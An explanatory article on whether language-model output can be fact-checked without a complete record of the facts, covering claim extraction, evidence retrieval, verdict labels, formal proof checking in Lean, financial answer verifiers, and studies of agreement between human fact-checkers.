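# Whether a language model can be fact-checked when no complete record of the facts exists

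## What fact-checking a language model involves

Fact-checking a statement means finding out whether it is true and showing the evidence. Journalists have long checked politicians' statements this way. Since about 2023, researchers have also built programs to check the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write far more than people could read, so software does most of the checking, usually with another language model.

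A language model assigns a probability to every string of words. Developers fit these probabilities to an enormous body of writing, then train the model further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. The initial fit rewards resemblance to the training text, and a false sentence can resemble that text closely. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on a language model's factual errors that holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. No pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, for example, and the 364 wrong dates read just as well as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the bound implies that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.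 Spelling and grammar do follow patterns, so the model can still state the wrong date in a well-formed sentence. Later training removes some of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it also preserves many, because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and so reward guessing. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), uneven training text can also make a false continuation more probable than the true one, particularly where the true fact is rare or its wording varies.

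Current models still make such errors. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims in circulation. They did so both before and after the charity published articles about that material.

### Checking one answer

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and that Kalai had completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The standard way to check such an answer has three steps.

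To extract claims, a language model splits the answer into statements that a reader can judge separately. Here there are three: that Adam Kalai wrote a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, that Kalai completed it in 2002, and that it has the title just given. Each claim has to include the context needed to check it. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "It does not have a king", which nobody can check until "Canada" replaces "It". Good extractors also leave out opinions and advice, because they can't be fact-checked.

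To retrieve evidence, the program uses each claim, or a question based on it, to search the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. It keeps the passages that look most relevant.

A verifier, the model or program that gives the verdict, compares each claim with the passages found by the search. Suppose the search has found a library record of the dissertation, dated 2001 and with a different title. The record supports one of the three claims, the one about the university, and contradicts those about the year and the title, both of which were in fact wrong.

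The procedure grew out of three systems. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split model-written biographies into "atomic facts" and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE used a language-model agent to search the web for each fact, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only claims that evidence could plausibly settle.

Researchers still use the same three steps. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Newer designs merge the steps to save time, which can change the evidence behind a verdict. In *EAVer* (2026), a single agent extracts the claims, groups them by subject and rates its confidence in each claim. It then searches only for groups that contain a claim of medium or low confidence. The agent judges the remaining claims from what it learned in training, without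 searching for them.

### Three verdicts

Suppose the search about Kalai had found only a short biography that mentions a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. The claims about the year and title would still be false, but this evidence would not show it. A verifier therefore needs three verdicts: *supported*, when the evidence backs the claim; *refuted*, when it contradicts the claim; and *insufficient*, when it does not settle the claim. The labels go back to *FEVER* (2018), a dataset whose annotators compared claims with Wikipedia and marked each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

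$R \models c$ means that the evidence $R$ establishes the claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ establishes that $c$ is false, in which case $c$ is *refuted*. A claim isn't refuted just because $R \not\models c$, since $R$ may have nothing to do with $c$. Song and colleagues count a claim with several parts as supported only if the evidence supports every part, and as refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. Wang and colleagues mention the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. A passage that names Musk only as CEO supports that part and leaves the other two open.

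Schemes with only two labels usually group unsettled claims with false ones. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore then merged the last two groups into one category, "unsupported". Only 16 of the 144 claims in that category had any evidence against them: the 9 contradicted claims and 7 unsettled ones with conflicting search results. A reader who sees that 45% of a model's claims are unsupported can't tell whether those claims are false or the search missed the right page.

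A verifier often lacks evidence for a claim because its search was inadequate. In Wang and colleagues' data, automatic retrieval was not enough to settle 222 of 661 claims. Annotators then searched by hand and found that 125 of the 222 were true. A verifier that treated a lack of evidence as refutation would have marked all 125 false.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's performance as a verifier depends on distinguishing claims that a reference omits from claims that it contradicts. They took 900 answers that a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness and had several models label them again using short reference answers. Under a prompt that required an answer to stay within the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the annotator had accepted, about three quarters of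 the correct ones. A prompt that made the distinction reduced these false alarms to 76. The number of real errors it missed rose from 4 to 47, but total mistakes still fell by two thirds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 improved much less, from 84 false alarms to 54, because it had raised far fewer to begin with. It is still unclear why the two models responded so differently to the same instruction.

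Even people can't always draw a clear line between a source that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues counted it as a contradiction when a model listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films and neither the film's Wikipedia page nor Faye's mentioned the other. They also counted it as a contradiction when a model wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity and his page had nothing about it. Inferring a contradiction from a missing mention is reasonable for a film credit but much weaker for a donation. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, dropped the rule that only an explicit denial can refute a claim, because the rule produced counter-intuitive verdicts. Some current systems label unverifiable and false claims separately but then treat them the same way. The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented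 Generation* (2026) has four labels, including "unverifiable" and "non-factual", but only "supported" counts in a claim's favour.

### What professional fact-checkers do

Professional fact-checkers do more than extract claims, retrieve evidence and reach a verdict. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, meaning methods whose output a second program can verify. It also draws on ethnographies and interview studies to describe a nine-stage professional routine, which it compares with what software does.

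| Stage | What the fact-checker does | Does software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Follows public debate for claims | Yes, as claim detection |
| Select | Picks the check-worthy claims, those important or doubtful enough to justify the effort | Yes, as a ranking |
| Match | Looks for earlier checks of the same claim | Yes, but with no criterion for when two claims are the same |
| Construct | Puts the claim into a form that evidence can settle | Largely not |
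| Gather | Collects evidence | Yes, as retrieval |
| Adjudicate | Weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict | Yes |
| Justify | Publishes the reasons and sources | Yes, but with no criterion for whether the evidence entails the reasons |
| Correct | Revises a published verdict when new evidence appears | Largely not |
| Intervene | Acts on the claim's spread and its effect on the public | Hardly at all |

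Automation thus largely omits construction and correction, and barely touches intervention. The missing construction stage matters most for language models. Kekatos and colleagues use the sentence "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." Before anyone can look for evidence, someone has to settle which population the sentence covers, between which dates, by what measure and in which revision of the statistics. Claim extractors replace pronouns with names, which settles none of this. Correction means returning to an old verdict when the evidence changes, which fact-checking organisations do by hand dozens of times a year. Some automatic checkers edit the text they have checked, but this is not the same as revising an old verdict.

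Professional fact-checkers also do more than compare a claim directly with the world. For *Anatomy of a fact check*, Graves (2017) helped produce a check at a national fact-checking organisation to study how the work is done. Where institutions were unsettled, verification rested on "factual coherence, rather than straightforward correspondence", meaning whether a claim fitted with the other things that reliable sources accepted.

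### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Papers on this subject use "ground truth" for three different things: the facts themselves, the evidence a checker consults, and the verdict a dataset records as correct. A case from FActScore shows how these can differ. Perplexity, a search-based system, wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. This appears to be true, and Wikipedia's page on *Românul* names him among the staff. But the annotators consulted Wikipedia's page on Arbore, which did not mention it, and labeled the claim "not supported". Min and colleagues later identified this as an annotation error.

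Their own usage shows how easily the meanings are confused. They define a fact's score by its support in a chosen source and say explicitly that they do not ask whether the fact is "globally true". But when they test their automatic verifier, they call the score from human labels the "ground truth". Valjakka and colleagues are more careful, using "true" in their formulas to mean only that a claim passed their annotation protocol.

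From here on, *ground truth* means only what is in fact the case, and *evidence* means the material a verifier consults. A *reference label*, called a gold label in many papers, is the verdict stored in a dataset. It usually comes from people, and it can be wrong.

### One claim, or a rate of error

A reader who wants to know when Kalai finished the dissertation needs the right verdict on one claim. A company choosing between two models needs to know how often each is wrong, and mistaken verdicts don't affect that rate if they cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. A verifier that wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones makes 20 mistakes, but its estimate that 60% are true is still correct. A verifier that wrongly accepts eight false claims and makes no other mistakes is far better on single claims, but its estimate is 68%.

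Min and colleagues found that a checker that judges individual facts better can still give a worse estimate of a model's overall score. ChatGPT, given passages from Wikipedia, judged individual facts better than a small LLaMA model combined with a word-likelihood test, but most of its mistakes were to label unsupported facts "supported". For biographies by an older model, InstructGPT, human labels gave a score of 42.5%, while the LLaMA combination estimated 41.1% and ChatGPT 47.6%. For Perplexity's biographies, ChatGPT's estimate was closer, so the better estimator depends on the model being checked. Full Fact works on both single claims and whole models. It checks individual claims, and its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* announces a public, auditable test of what the leading models produce.

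### The sceptical argument

All of this invites a doubt about whether the enterprise can succeed at all. Stated as an argument, it runs:

1. To fact-check a claim is to compare it with the facts.
2. At the scale at which language models write, this requires a record of the facts.
3. No record of the facts is complete.
4. The substitutes for a complete record, namely agreeing sources, human labels and other models, can share the error that the check is meant to find.

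Therefore nobody can fact-check a language model against ground truth.

Premise 1 looks like little more than a definition. Premise 2 rests on the money and time that human checking takes. Someone who doubts a single claim can phone the university, but human checking in the FActScore study cost about $4 per biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies in its larger comparison would have cost about $26,000. Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 15 to 30 minutes to check a short answer, even with software built to help them. In support of premise 3, Kekatos and colleagues hold that nobody can show that a search of the open web has found everything relevant.

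The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Perplexity wrongly credited the producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for the film *Kick*. A sentence in Wikipedia made the same mistake, but a Wikipedia table listed only one award. A verifier that retrieved only the sentence would have found that it agreed with Perplexity's claim. If errors spread this way, a check is most likely to find no problem when the model and its checker share the same error.

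Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) make a related argument mathematically in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They treat the truth as the set of all correct statements, and a model's possible outputs as another set. A detector must eventually determine whether all the outputs lie inside the truth. They prove that a detector that sees only true statements will in general fail, however many it sees and however much computing power it has. If it also sees false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed, provided the possible versions of the truth can be put in a numbered list. The theorem concerns whether a model ever errs, which is a cruder question than whether a given claim is false or how often errors occur. It also assumes that the labels are correct, which premise 4 puts in doubt.

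## Which claims can be checked

According to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, checking claims at scale requires a record of the facts. This is true of many claims, such as those about the year of Kalai's doctorate. But some claims can be checked by calculation alone, and no record could settle others, because they have no definite meaning or their outcome is still open. How much the argument proves therefore depends on what kinds of claim a language model makes.

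### Four conditions

A checkable claim meets four conditions:

1. It is true or false. "Please reply by Friday" is neither.
2. Its meaning is definite, so that people who agree on all the evidence will also agree on the verdict.
3. The matter is settled at a stated date. On polling day nobody has won the election yet.
4. Someone can obtain evidence that decides it.

Because of the last two conditions, whether a claim can be checked depends on who is checking it and when. A judge can check a claim that rests on a sealed court file, but a journalist can't until the court unseals it. Language models seldom date their statements, so the checker has to supply a date. "Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" was true in October 2026 but false by December.

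A claim can be verifiable in principle without being checkable. Julius Caesar either sneezed on the day he crossed the Rubicon or he didn't, and a companion could have said which, but no evidence survives. A checkable claim can also be false, like the claim that Kalai finished in 2002. Whether a claim is check-worthy is a separate judgement about priorities.

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps annotators find factual claims in political speech. It defines a statement as verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker's search. Caesar's sneeze passes that test even though the search would be hopeless, so the standard is looser than the four conditions. The paper also separates verifiability from check-worthiness, because the two were mixed up in earlier datasets. In one dataset of tweets about COVID-19, a tweet accused Democrats and the media of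 using the virus to scare people. Annotators marked it as check-worthy, although no objective evidence can verify such a motive. They marked a report that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown as not check-worthy, although anyone could confirm it.

Opinions are also hard to classify because many of them contain factual claims. Some earlier annotation schemes excluded all opinions, so they would exclude the factual claim "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" if a speaker put "I believe" in front of it. Ni and colleagues call this the opinion-with-fact problem, and they solve it by counting a sentence as a factual claim if it explicitly presents some verifiable fact, whatever else it contains. In one of their examples, a governor spoke of "needed" projects such as widening a stretch of the I-10 motorway to six lanes. A checker can find out whether the state is widening the road,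 but a verdict of "supported" on that point does not cover the governor's judgement that the road needs widening.

Even with these definitions, experts did not always agree on which sentences qualified. Two doctoral students who knew the field labelled 816 sentences from governors' speeches from 2022. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the tweets it was 0.58. Most disagreements were over sentences that could be read as either a feeling or an assertion of fact. After discussion, the two settled on 521 factual claims, so more than a third of the sentences had nothing to check.

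### What would settle a claim

Claims that pass all four conditions still differ in the evidence that decides them.

| What settles the claim | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or proof | 7,381 × 4,096 = 30,232,576 | The rules of arithmetic or logic |
| A record that itself makes the fact | A company came into legal existence on 3 May | The register of companies |
| Observation or documents | Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul* | Witnesses, letters, old issues of the paper |
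| Causal or statistical inference | A drug lowers the death rate from a disease | Data, and a sound method of reasoning from them |

A checker can verify a calculation without a complete record of the facts. No table could list every product of two whole numbers, because there are infinitely many, but a checker can multiply the two numbers in question. Premise 2 is therefore false for calculations.

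A register of companies matters, but only that one register, because entry in it brings the company into existence. Official election results work the same way, since the declaration makes a candidate the elected member. Whether that candidate received the most votes depends on the ballots, and a recount can show that the declaration was mistaken. Most of what language models write about people and events has to be checked against documents or observation, and premise 2 still applies to those claims.

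In mathematics, a proof can make a claim checkable without a record of the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, whose positions determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody could have looked up the answer. Until that day, the hypothesis was definite and, as it turns out, true, but it was not a checkable claim because no available evidence could settle it.

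The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. A small program called a kernel accepts each step only if a rule of the system allows it. The kernel needs no information about whether the theorem is true or what it is about.

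The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted it. Using more than one kernel protects against a bug in any single one, and Lean had already had such a bug. Two of the kernels also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

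The proof builds on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics, but the checkers did not treat it as a database of facts to be taken on trust. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran an independent kernel over all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the results depend, and found that they rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathlib is incomplete, but a missing theorem cannot lead the kernel to accept something false. Whoever writes the proof has to prove that theorem too, because a proof with a gap fails to compile.

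### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks that code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to establish that this statement is the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling a statement only confirms that it is well formed.

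Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who knew only that the Lean code checks would wrongly think it had verified the paper's main result.

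The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement was in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. Number theorists had also read it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, was a less favourable case. Its statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the most intricate groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem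 could be proved from them, since a mistake in them would probably have made it false.

The same gap appears in ordinary business claims. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built a verifier for numerical answers about company accounts. Their example asks for Apple's total operating expenses in its 2025 financial year. A language model proposes which figures and which formula the question calls for. The program then takes the figures from Apple's official filing and the formula from the filing or another documented source, never from the answer under test. With *v* as that answer, in millions of dollars, it writes

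$$(x_1 = 34{,}550) \land (x_2 = 27{,}601) \land (\hat v = x_1 + x_2) \land (|\hat v - v| \le 0.5).$$

Here $x_1$ is spending on research and development, $x_2$ is selling and administrative cost, and the last condition allows for rounding. The verdict comes from a solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. An answer of 62,151 satisfies the conditions. VeriFin rejects an answer of 57,467, the total for 2024, because it doesn't satisfy them. If the program can't find the figures or an authorised formula, it gives no verdict.

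Hall and colleagues put 600 such questions to six language models and checked the answers with VeriFin, which rejected about 1,375 wrong answers and accepted none. When a language model judged one model's answers directly, it accepted 87 wrong ones. But VeriFin also rejected between 37 and 73 correct answers from each model, and for the weakest model it rejected 73 and accepted only 35. None of these errors were in the arithmetic; in one case the program compared a correct figure for 2025 with the accounts for 2026, and in another it confused the net value of a company's property with the gross value. The test also favoured VeriFin, because the questions came from the same company-filed calculation rules that it uses. On two sets of questions from other sources, it again accepted no wrong answers, but it failed to give a verdict far more often. It gave none for 20 of 67 answers from GPT-5.5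 in one set and 80 of 403 in the other.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on harder material. On one model's answers to VeriFin's 600 questions, the system accepted 1 of 96 wrong answers. On 357 multi-step financial analyses, which can't be checked against a single filed figure, it accepted 21 of 190 wrong ones and rejected 65 of 167 correct ones. A language model sorted the 190 errors by cause, without human review. It attributed only 2 to faulty arithmetic or accounting rules, 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation. One agent, asked how significant a division of Caterpillar was, divided the division's revenue by the whole company's and got 19.1%. The reference answer was 17.5%, calculated by dividing by the total revenue of the reported divisions. Both calculations are correct, and the question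 didn't specify which total to use.

One safeguard is to translate a claim into a formula twice and check that the two versions agree. *FormaFin* (2026) uses a language model to turn financial clauses into formulas, then checks other models' answers against the results. These checks caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct ones. When two separately produced formulas were provably equivalent, as they were for 89% of the questions, the checks wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers. However, two translators can misread a clause in the same way, and a proof of equivalence would not detect that error.

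### Hard cases

A prediction such as "Unemployment will fall next year" can have a definite meaning, but its truth isn't settled yet. It should be marked "insufficient" until the figures are out. A verifier that marks it refuted because most economists expect a rise has checked what economists expect, which is a separate claim that can be checked today.

The claim "Crime is rising" is hard to check because it doesn't specify which crimes, where, since when, or whether by police records or surveys of victims. Burglary can fall while fraud rises, for example. *And That's a Fact* (2024) describes a similar problem in Vollsmose, a Danish housing area. Police there claimed progress with integration and cited lower crime rates than in the neighbouring city for eight of its nine parts. The fact-checking programme Detektor accused them of picking convenient figures. Two months later it criticised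 a broadcaster for suggesting, from interviews with 11 women, that integration there had failed. Both criticisms may have been fair, but viewers still could not tell whether integration was working, because the criticisms concerned the evidence for each claim and nobody had defined "working".

Ni and colleagues count "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable, since rankings and surveys bear on it, but less so than a version that names a ranking. The sentence can be checked because every well-known ranking places MIT near the top, so any reasonable reading gives the same verdict. The four conditions seem to rule it out because "best" has no definite meaning, but that is too strict when the vagueness doesn't change the verdict. If the same claim were made about a university placed 15th in one ranking and 90th in another, the verdict would depend on the reading. The practical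 test for a vague claim, including the one about crime, is therefore to spell out the reasonable readings and see whether they lead to different verdicts. If they do, the checker has to choose a reading and report which one.

A single good study refutes the claim "No study has shown X." Confirming it is much harder, because the checker would have to know of every study, including unpublished ones and those in languages nobody on the team reads. A checker can establish only that a search of particular databases, up to a particular date, found no such study. The checker also needs to define "shown", because readers might disagree about whether a small trial with a weak result counts.

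Suppose a model writes that a mayor privately apologised to a neighbour over the garden fence in 1987. The claim is either true or false, but if both people are dead and left no known record, nobody can check it, however much they spend. This makes such claims the most awkward case for anyone measuring a model's accuracy. If a diary turns up, the claim becomes checkable.

Some causal claims meet all four conditions, and others fail the one on evidence even if everyone agrees on the data. "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" can be checked, because randomised trials compared patients who received the drug with patients who did not and found no benefit. "The new government caused the recovery" can't be tested this way, since nobody can run the same year again under the old government. Economists can estimate the effect, but their estimates rest on assumptions that other economists may reasonably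 reject.

### The dispute over political fact-checking

Political scientists debated these limits before language models existed. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treated a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rated predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. They traced both habits to a "naïve political epistemology", the assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. They argued that this assumption leads fact-checkers to mistake politicians' disagreements about how to interpret the evidence for lies.

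Both complaints are sound, but neither shows that political claims in general are uncheckable. The first calls for splitting compound statements, and the second for waiting until the matter is settled. Uscinski later allowed that the method suits a class of "verifiable statements". That class appears to cover a good deal of politics, at least in governors' speeches. Ni and colleagues counted 521 of 816 sentences as verifiable, although they included sentences that were only partly so.

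Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had overgeneralised. Some of their examples came from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and they gave no figures for how common the bad practices were. Amazeen cited figures from a study that found fact-checkers highly consistent with one another, and treated this consistency as a point in their favour.

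Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, rejected that inference. Fact-checkers might agree because they all have access to the truth or because they share political biases, and their agreement doesn't show which. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or contested causes.

Uscinski is logically right that agreement between fact-checkers doesn't prove they are accurate, though disagreement is more informative. Suppose two fact-checkers each call every claim either true or false, and they give opposite verdicts on a share *d* of the claims. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those claims, so their average error rate is at least *d*/2. If they disagree about 20% of claims, they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. If they never disagree, the minimum is zero, but they could still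 both be wrong about every claim. High agreement removes one reason for distrust, but fact-checkers may still share a bias, which is Uscinski's concern. Testing for shared bias requires evidence other than more verdicts, such as an official count that later settled a claim.

### How often fact-checkers agree

The largest comparison is *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023). They collected over 22,000 articles that two American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, published between 2016 and 2022, and used software to find claims that both had checked. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 had a match among PolitiFact's. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of these, or 69.6%.

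Lee and colleagues then read through the 228 cases where the ratings differed. In 98, the difference came from the rating scales, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59, the two outlets had stressed different aspects of the claim. Both found, for example, that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim "False" and PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Another 57 were pairs of similar claims with different key facts. Some of the remaining 14 differed because the outlets had checked at different times, and only one of the 749 was a real contradiction.

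Nearly all the disagreement came from what the claim meant, when it was checked, or how the outlet labelled its verdict, and hardly any came from the two outlets reading the same evidence in opposite ways. However, Lee and colleagues decided which differences to explain away, and a stricter reader might count some of the 59 differences of focus as disagreements. The raw agreement rate is also less impressive than it looks, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that turn out to be false. Snopes rated 28.65% of its claims true or mostly true, and PolitiFact 10.95%. Two outlets that assigned verdicts at random in those proportions could agree up to 67% of the time on whether a claim was broadly true or broadly false. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed 74.2% of the time after Lee and colleagues merged "Mostly False" with "False" and "Mostly True" with "True".

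Smaller studies that sorted claims by hand found less agreement. Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The abstract of an early version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports that both had checked only about one statement in ten and that their ratings of those showed little agreement. According to Lee and colleagues, the version published in 2018 found that the two agreed on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but diverged in the middle of the scale, where politicians had used ambiguous language. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of three fact-checkers by Marietta and colleagues. The three agreed that climate change exists, which can be measured, but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, which involve both causes and the future.

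Differences in rating scales make such comparisons even harder. Kekatos and colleagues note that each organisation has its own scale, from PolitiFact's six-point "Truth-O-Meter" to a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable", with no agreed way to convert one into another. All the agreement rates cover only claims that two outlets both chose to check, and PolitiFact had published no matching verdict for 93.6% of Snopes's claims.

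## Dividing a text into claims

Snopes and PolitiFact start from a claim that somebody has already picked out, but a language model's answer usually contains many claims. Checkers therefore divide the text first, then search for evidence and give a verdict on each part. One verdict on a whole paragraph is of little use to a reader, because most paragraphs could mix true statements with false ones. Evidence is also easier to find for a single claim. Few single pages cover everything in a paragraph about a chemist's life, but a search for the date of one prize usually succeeds.

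Dividing a text into claims takes two operations. Decomposition breaks sentences into smaller claims. Decontextualisation restores what a claim loses outside its paragraph, such as names, dates and scope.

A claim with too little context can be matched to the wrong evidence. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a search may find a page about a different Ann Jansson that seems to support the claim. Too much context can leave a true claim unsupported. If the claim also gives the footballer's date of birth and club, a page that confirms everything except the birthday no longer supports it. Gunjal and Durrett's rule is to choose the version that the most documents would support, from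 those that identify the right person or event. Nobody can count those documents, so in practice the rule means identifying Jansson as "the Swedish footballer" rather than by her birthday.

To measure the harm from added context, Gunjal and Durrett had a language model write articles that confirmed a claim but left out one of the added details. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims lost their support, compared with 3.9% with the stricter prompt from SAFE, the search-based checker. After reading these cases, Gunjal and Durrett blamed unnecessary context for nearly three quarters of those from the simple prompt and fewer than half of those from the SAFE prompt.

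### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a claim extractor called Claimify and a set of tests for extractors in general. Claimify takes a question and a model's answer, and works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software splits the answer into sentences and attaches neighbouring sentences to each one as context.
2. In the selection step, a language model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims the unverifiable parts from mixed ones.
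3. In the disambiguation step, the model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning and decides whether the context settles which is right.
4. In the decomposition step, it divides each remaining sentence into claims that make sense alone. Square brackets mark words it has inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The third step, which was new, handles sentences with more than one possible meaning. Suppose a sentence credits AI with progress in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things, or that A worked on energy and B on farming. If the context explains that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify uses that reading too. If the context only calls both companies "environmental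 pioneers", Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This keeps misreadings out of the check, but any false statements in the discarded sentence go unchecked.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and several other claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All the extractors used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also did most of the grading, and people checked samples of its work.

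The first test was entailment, which means a claim must be true if the source text is true. Claimify passed on 99.0% of its claims, level with VeriScore at 99.2% and ahead of SAFE at 96.6%. But an extractor can do well on entailment by producing only a few safe claims, so the second test measured coverage. It breaks each sentence into elements and checks whether the claims include the verifiable ones and leave out the rest. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the claims should include the two numbers but not "iconic". Claimify handled 87.9% of elements correctly. It was right 91.8% of the time on the simpler question of whether a sentence contains any factual claim. VeriScore captured only 56.1% of the verifiable elements. Claimify captured 87.6%, so about one in eight never reached the verifier.

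The third test, for decontextualisation, checks whether missing context would change the verdict. Suppose an answer says that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense alone, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of health care, and the verifier would then refute something the answer never said. For each claim, Metropolitansky and Larson produced a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both and compared the results. When they searched with Google, the results were acceptable for 80.6% of Claimify's claims and about 78% of the other extractors' claims.

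The remaining fifth includes the 11.5% of Claimify's claims whose short and long versions received opposite verdicts. Some of these reversals may come from the search engine returning different pages for different wordings. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the long one. For example, a page about a building designer named Miller could support the claim that people have called Miller an architect, even though the source sentence meant the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

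Extraction looks better when people simply read the claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two readers examined 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer, 13 that needed more context, and three omissions. However, they judged context only by whether each claim made sense alone, and the claim about John Smith would pass that test.

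An extractor can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an answer that gives the wrong birthday for a man named Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor writes the right date into the claim, the verifier approves the claim and the model's error is counted as a correct fact.

### How the unit changes the score

In the sentence "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891, discovered polonium with her husband in 1898 and won her first Nobel Prize in 1904," only the last date is wrong, since she won the prize in 1903. The share of the sentence's claims that are true depends on how a checker divides it.

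| Division | Claims | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim for each event | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Separate claims for each event, each date and the husband's part | 7 | 6 | 86% |
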